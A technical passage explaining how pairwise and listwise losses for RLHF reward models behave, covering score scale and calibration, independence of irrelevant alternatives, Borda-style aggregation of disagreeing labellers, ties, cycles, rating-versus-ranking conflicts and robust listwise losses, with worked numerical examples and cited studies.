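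With many judgments per pair, the Bradley-Terry loss determines the gap between the two responses' scores, but that gap measures how consistently people prefer one response, not how much better it is. If 99% of people prefer the version of an answer without a typo, the gap is log 99 ≈ 4.6. If an error in a medical answer is so hard to notice that only 60% prefer the correct answer, the gap is about 0.4. Most pairs get only one judgment, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens, so the final gap depends on the network, the other training pairs and when training stops.

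Benchmarks that check only the order of responses can therefore miss important differences between reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output, it proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the policy much more slowly than one that gets many pairs wrong, if the accurate model's rewards vary less across the policy's own responses.

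For example, suppose a policy gives A, B, C and D a probability of 25% each. One reward model gives them rewards of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, which ranks all four correctly. Another gives them 3, 0, 1 and 2, which gets half of the pairs wrong. Reinforcement learning initially pushes each response up by its probability times its reward minus the average reward. The push on A is 0.25 × (0.03 − 0.015) = 0.00375 with the first model and 0.25 × (3 − 1.5) = 0.375 with the second, so the less accurate model raises A 100 times as fast.

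An obvious fix is to rescale the rewards, as GRPO does when it divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation. This solves the problem in the example, but it also gives a prompt whose rewards differ by a meaningless 0.01 the same influence as one with large, real differences.

### Calibrated ranking losses

Search companies encountered the scale problem in advertising, where the predicted chance of a click helps set the price of an ad. The losses of RankNet, ListNet and ApproxNDCG don't constrain the average score, and *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can drift during training. The model computes all scores with the same weights, so an update that corrects the order can also move the average, and the loss doesn't correct that shift. Within 100,000 training steps on Istella's data, average scores drifted to the order of 10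 with RankNet's loss, 1,000 with the softmax loss and 10,000 with ApproxNDCG. Scores that large can eventually cause numerical failures.

One of their remedies adds a virtual item to every list, with a score fixed at 0. If we give it a label of 1.5 in the running example, A and B should score above 0, and C and D below 0. Under RankNet's loss, the four comparisons with the virtual item add 1.45 to the total. If every score rose by 100, the loss on the original six pairs would stay at 2.24, but the added part would rise to 199.

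Another remedy adds an ordinary regression loss to the ranking loss. Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2022), in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, point out that the two can pull in different directions. Suppose two documents have click probabilities of 80% and 20%. A logistic regression loss is lowest when the sigmoid of each score equals its click probability, which requires scores of 1.39 and −1.39, a gap of 2.77. The softmax loss wants a gap of log 4 ≈ 1.39. Bai and colleagues replace the exponentials in the softmax with sigmoids:

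$$\frac{\text{sigmoid}(s_i)}{\sum_j \text{sigmoid}(s_j)} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The same scores then minimize both losses. On Microsoft's public data, with grades reduced to relevant or irrelevant, the plain softmax loss gave an average log loss of 23.8, compared with 0.60 for regression alone. The combined loss was best or close to best on both ranking and calibration across the public data sets, and YouTube Search adopted it.

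Calibrated losses need labels on an absolute scale, such as clicks, which comparisons between responses don't provide. Training a reward model with them would require ratings in addition to comparisons, or a judgment of whether each response is acceptable. *Explain then Rank* (2024) adds that these losses are hard to transfer to rankers built on language models, partly because the models' size leaves little memory for long lists.

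### What a near-copy does to the odds

Plackett-Luce inherits Luce's choice axiom, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) explain in *RLHF and IIA* why it fails for text. Suppose a model guesses someone's favorite pet, and half of people prefer the answer "dog" and half prefer "cat". If "feline" is added as a third answer, the odds between each pair are even, so Plackett-Luce gives each answer a one-third chance. But people who prefer "dog" have no reason to switch, so more plausibly "dog" keeps its half, and "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each.

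The effect on training depends on what labellers report. Suppose dog lovers rank "dog" first, cat lovers rank it last, and everyone orders the other two responses at random. The table shows the odds of "dog" against "cat" that a model would learn from unlimited data. The true odds are 1.

| What labellers report | Loss | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | All pairs | 1.00 |
| Full ranking | Plackett-Luce | 0.78 |
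| Favorite only | Softmax | 2.00 |
| Favorite only | Favorite paired with each of the others | 2.00 |

Splitting rankings into pairs solves the problem only if labellers rank every response. If they report only a favorite, they choose "dog" half of the time and "cat" a quarter of the time, so pairing the favorite with each of the other responses gives the same 2 to 1 odds as the softmax. This pairing is safe when people's choices follow the Plackett-Luce model, which they don't in this example.

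When a list contains several similar responses, the people who like them divide their choices among them, which can lead a policy to prefer the less popular kind of response. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of response and 40% like another, and a list contains two of the first kind and one of the second. If the first group divides evenly, people choose the three responses 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, so the softmax loss gives the highest reward to the less popular kind.

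Xu and colleagues prove a general version for lists of *K* ≥ 3 responses. If the language model produces the popular kind with probability ζ, training on favorites eventually makes the policy produce only the unpopular kind whenever the share of people who prefer the popular kind is below

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}$$

The threshold is the average share of popular responses in lists that contain both kinds. If people pick popular responses from these lists less often than random choice would, the model scores them below the other kind. When 80% of generated responses are popular (ζ = 0.8) and each list has four responses (*K* = 4), the threshold is 66%, so the model scores popular responses lower even if 60% of people prefer them. The threshold rises further if the language model favors popular responses more strongly. With two responses per list, the threshold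 is 50%, which matches majority preference.

Xu and colleagues also tested this on a trained reward model. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. They also used GPT-4 to simulate a labeller who looked for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. The labeller chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, whether it was given one response from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

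The reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of test choices correctly. The one trained on favorites from lists of four did worse than chance and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher, because the single GPT-3.5 response won about 30% of the time and each GPT-4 response only about 23%. The experiment used one prompt and a deliberately lopsided list, so it shows how this failure can arise but not how often it does in practice. Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 method used the same loss and list length, and its four texts were all sampled, so they could easily have included near-copies.

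Even with pairs, methods that score a response by its raw probability can underweight a preferred idea that has fewer wordings. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 equivalent wordings to an idea with 100. To match preferences between individual texts, the policy must make each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. It then expresses the first idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues prove that the original SLiC loss can fail in this way, and they expect it to favor long answers, which have more possible wordings. DPO avoids this failure on pairs because it divides by the reference model's probabilities.

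### Whose order does a reward model learn?

RankNet's loss assumes that disagreement is noise around one shared set of scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when people want different things, the same loss orders responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average chance of being preferred to another response.

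Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove that minimizing the loss ranks responses in the order of their actual average win rates against the others. The gradient for a response is the sum of the differences between its predicted and actual win rates against each of the others. This sum is zero at the minimum, so the response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores must have the same order as the actual averages. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation back to Zermelo.

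Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, which makes A the Condorcet winner, but B has the highest average. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. Training on the whole rankings with Plackett-Luce makes the error larger, raising the prediction to 62%.

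*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that Borda can pass over the Condorcet winner in this way. Borda's choice is often defensible. In this example, nobody ranks B last, while 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broadly acceptable compromises, with the drawback that bland responses can beat distinctive ones.

A more serious objection is that the winner depends on which other responses are compared. Without C, the model would prefer A to B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) produced such a reversal in simulated RLHF. With two options, the trained policy almost always chose the one the majority preferred, but adding a third made it almost always choose the other.

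Near-copies of C would raise B's average further, so duplicates affect pairwise training too. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding near-copies can substantially change the learned rewards. They propose giving less weight to responses with many close neighbors. In a test on one prompt, with language models as labellers, near-copies changed the weighted model's rewards much less than the standard model's. The method needs a measure of similarity, so someone still has to decide which differences between responses count.

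The Borda result also assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model uses the same weights to score all responses, and Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a linear reward model with this constraint can rank one response above another even if every labeller prefers the second.

### When some people care more than others

Comparisons count how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US. If this information has a value of 10 for the 20% of users who need it and −1 for everyone else, its average value is 1.2. But responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

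If personal variation has the same well-behaved distribution for every response, the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as their average value. In general, though, no method can recover average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each response. A wide range indicates that people may disagree about the response, or that labelling instructions may conflict. They tested this on public data in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. A range-predicting model that used the low end of each range did so for 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the standard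 model.

### Ties and cycles

The Borda result also holds with ties if each tied response gets half a win, which corresponds to RankNet's target of one half. Dropping ties, as InstructGPT does, can greatly exaggerate small differences. Suppose 90% of labellers call two responses equal, 8% prefer the first and 2% prefer the second. With half wins, the first response wins 53% of the time and the score gap is 0.12. If ties are dropped, it wins 80% of the time and the gap is 1.39.

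Majority preferences can also form a cycle even when every labeller is consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The three responses get equal scores, as they did when a single judge's preferences formed a cycle.

An alternative to scoring responses is to find a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. For this cycle, it gives each response a probability of one third. In the earlier example, it always chooses A, with or without C. Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to language models by training a policy against versions of itself. But a maximal lottery always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it gives A to everyone, including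 the 40% who like it least. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies of a response can affect a maximal lottery, although exact copies don't.

### Ratings and rankings can disagree

Ratings could in principle show how strongly people prefer one response to another, which pairwise comparisons don't, but the two kinds of judgment often conflict. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate pairwise choices for the same responses. They converted the ratings into comparisons and found that the two formats disagreed in about 60% of cases. These disagreements include both reversals and cases where only one format gave a tie.

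| Result | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27% | 14% |
| Both tied | 13% | 28% |
| Tied in one format only | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

Most of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons involves ties, but when both methods produced a winner, people's winners differed about a third of the time. Different people did the rating and the comparing, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. That can't explain the conflict in GPT-3.5's results, because the same model did both. In one case, people rating responses one at a time penalized a dense response, but people comparing two responses preferred it to a duller one.

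The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a chatbot. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's, the win rate rose by 11.2 points with the comparison-trained model and 5.3 with the ratings-trained one. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. An evaluation based on comparisons may therefore favor systems trained on comparisons.

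### Training for rankings that may be wrong

The correction for ranking errors in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* gives a weight ρ to the least favorable ranking:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = (1 - \rho)\, L(\text{given ranking}) + \rho\, \max_{\text{rankings}} L$$

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* proves that the worst ranking always lists the responses from lowest score to highest, so there is no need to check every ranking. In the running example, that order is D, C, A, B, with a loss of 7.16. With ρ = 0.05, the total loss is 0.95 × 1.923 + 0.05 × 7.16 ≈ 2.19.

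The extra term penalizes large gaps between scores. For two responses in the right order, the loss equals RankNet's with a target of 0.95 instead of 1, so it is lowest at a gap of log 19 ≈ 2.94. This also helps with the scale problem, because a single comparison can no longer push two scores apart without limit.

The table compares Plackett-Luce training with and without the correction when some training rankings are wrong. It gives the percentage of clean test pairs that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy ordered correctly, calculated from the reported rank correlations.

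| Training rankings | Plackett-Luce | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.1 | 67.4 | 67.0 |
| Closest neighbors swapped in every list | 66.1 | 66.4 | 66.0 |
| Worse response moved to the top in 40% of lists | 66.1 | 66.5 | 64.7 |
| Worse response moved to the top in every list | 55.2 | 57.3 | 53.8 |

Most of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The correction clearly helps only when every list has the wrong winner, and a weight of 0.10 makes results worse even in that case. The correction also treats disagreement between labellers as error. If 40% of labellers really prefer a different order, the robust loss makes the model less confident, but the model still learns a single order for everyone.
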